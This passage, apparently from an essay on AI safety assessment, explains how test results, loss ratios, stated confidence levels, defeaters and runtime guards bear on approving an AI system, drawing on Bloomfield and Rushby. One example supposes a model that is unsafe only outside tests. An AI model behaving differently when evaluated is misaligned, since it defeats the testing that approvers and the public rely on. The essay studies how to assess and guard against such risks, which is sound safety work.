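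A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so an approver can work out beforehand how strong the evidence has to be. Kaur also treats the standard of evidence as a matter for decision theory. For an approver who starts from even odds, the 520 clean prompts in the AdvBench example justify approval only if L is below 1.3.

More tests can't always lower the odds of danger enough. In the earlier example of a model that might be unsafe only outside tests, the odds stopped falling at 1 in 6. If wrongly approving that model would do more than six times as much harm as needlessly delaying it, no number of passes will justify approval.

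Dividing systems into dangerous and acceptable is crude when harm grows with the number of failures. An assessor who has a probability for each of the four possible failure rates can calculate the expected number of failures instead. After 1,000 passes, it is about 329 in a million uses, and 86% of that figure comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 in 1,000. Approval makes sense if the benefit of one use is more than about 1/3,000 of the harm from one failure. This calculation doesn't require anyone to accept a graded claim, though a regulator may still want one to write into a licence and check later.

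The loss ratio also explains how the same test record can justify asserting a bold claim for one purpose and only a modest claim for another. Suppose testers adopt "never fails" as a conjecture after 1,000 passes. By the assessor's probabilities, another 10,000 trials have a 57% chance of refuting it. If they do, the testers have lost little and found a fault that engineers can repair. The assessor is already almost certain of "at most 1 in 1,000", which makes it a poor target for further testing but a good ground for deployment. It is therefore consistent for the testers to pursue the bold conjecture while the operator relies on the modest claim. Problems arise when nobody knows which purpose a claim serves, as happened to the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case.

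### Confidence and doubts in safety cases

Safety engineers already separate the strength of a claim from the confidence it needs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want an assurance case, their broader term for a safety case, to state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that judgment. For example, assessors might be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. They should expect to be wrong about one such claim in 20. By the loss-ratio rule, 95% confidence is enough only if a wrong approval does less than 19 times as much harm as a needless delay.

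The confidence required depends on the decision as well as the system. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm could occur before anyone noticed a mistaken approval, and whether people could recover from it. A small trial that the operator can stop within an hour has a lower loss ratio than a worldwide release, so it needs less evidence. Miller's advice about reversible actions can therefore be applied through the loss ratio.

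An overall confidence figure can hide a gap in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask assessors to record each doubt as a "defeater", attached to the step it challenges. In the running example, one defeater might be that the test inputs don't resemble real use, and another that the trials weren't independent. Before the case is finished, someone has to refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. The argument should also be "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors can't think of any new information that would change their judgment.

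Bloomfield and Rushby say assessors should ask how much a result adds to their prior belief in a claim and whether it also supports the opposite claim. Assessors should also distinguish what a test measured from the useful conclusion they draw from it. Getting from the measured claim "we ran these tests and found no errors" to the useful claim "the program contains no unreachable code" takes a theory of what the tests can reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories, so random testing and red-teaming give "very low confidence".

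One of their remedies is a guard, a separate component that checks the AI system's behaviour while it runs. When a result is hard to produce but easy to check, engineers can justify a strong claim about the guard without making the same claim about the AI system. They also think arguments from a system's design are generally stronger than probabilistic ones. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that the core has enough but is very unlikely to explode. The strong claim is easier to justify than the modest one here, though not by testing.

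Popper's complaint that a claim may be probable only because it says little applies to approval rules too. In the running example, "at most 1 in 100" is certain, so a maker who could choose that limit would satisfy the loss-ratio rule however great the loss from a wrong approval. A vague phrase like "acceptably safe" would also satisfy the rule, but its weakness would be less obvious. Levi's rule penalises empty claims, but the assessor decides how large the penalty is.

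When safety and confidence are stated separately, a maker who loosens the limit to gain confidence has to state the looser limit, which makes the change harder to hide. The approver should also set the limit according to the harm at stake, before seeing the test record. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question, and report a judgment that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that human drivers cause. Under that standard, a carmaker that proved beyond doubt that its software was as safe as a human driver would still fall short by a factor of 100.
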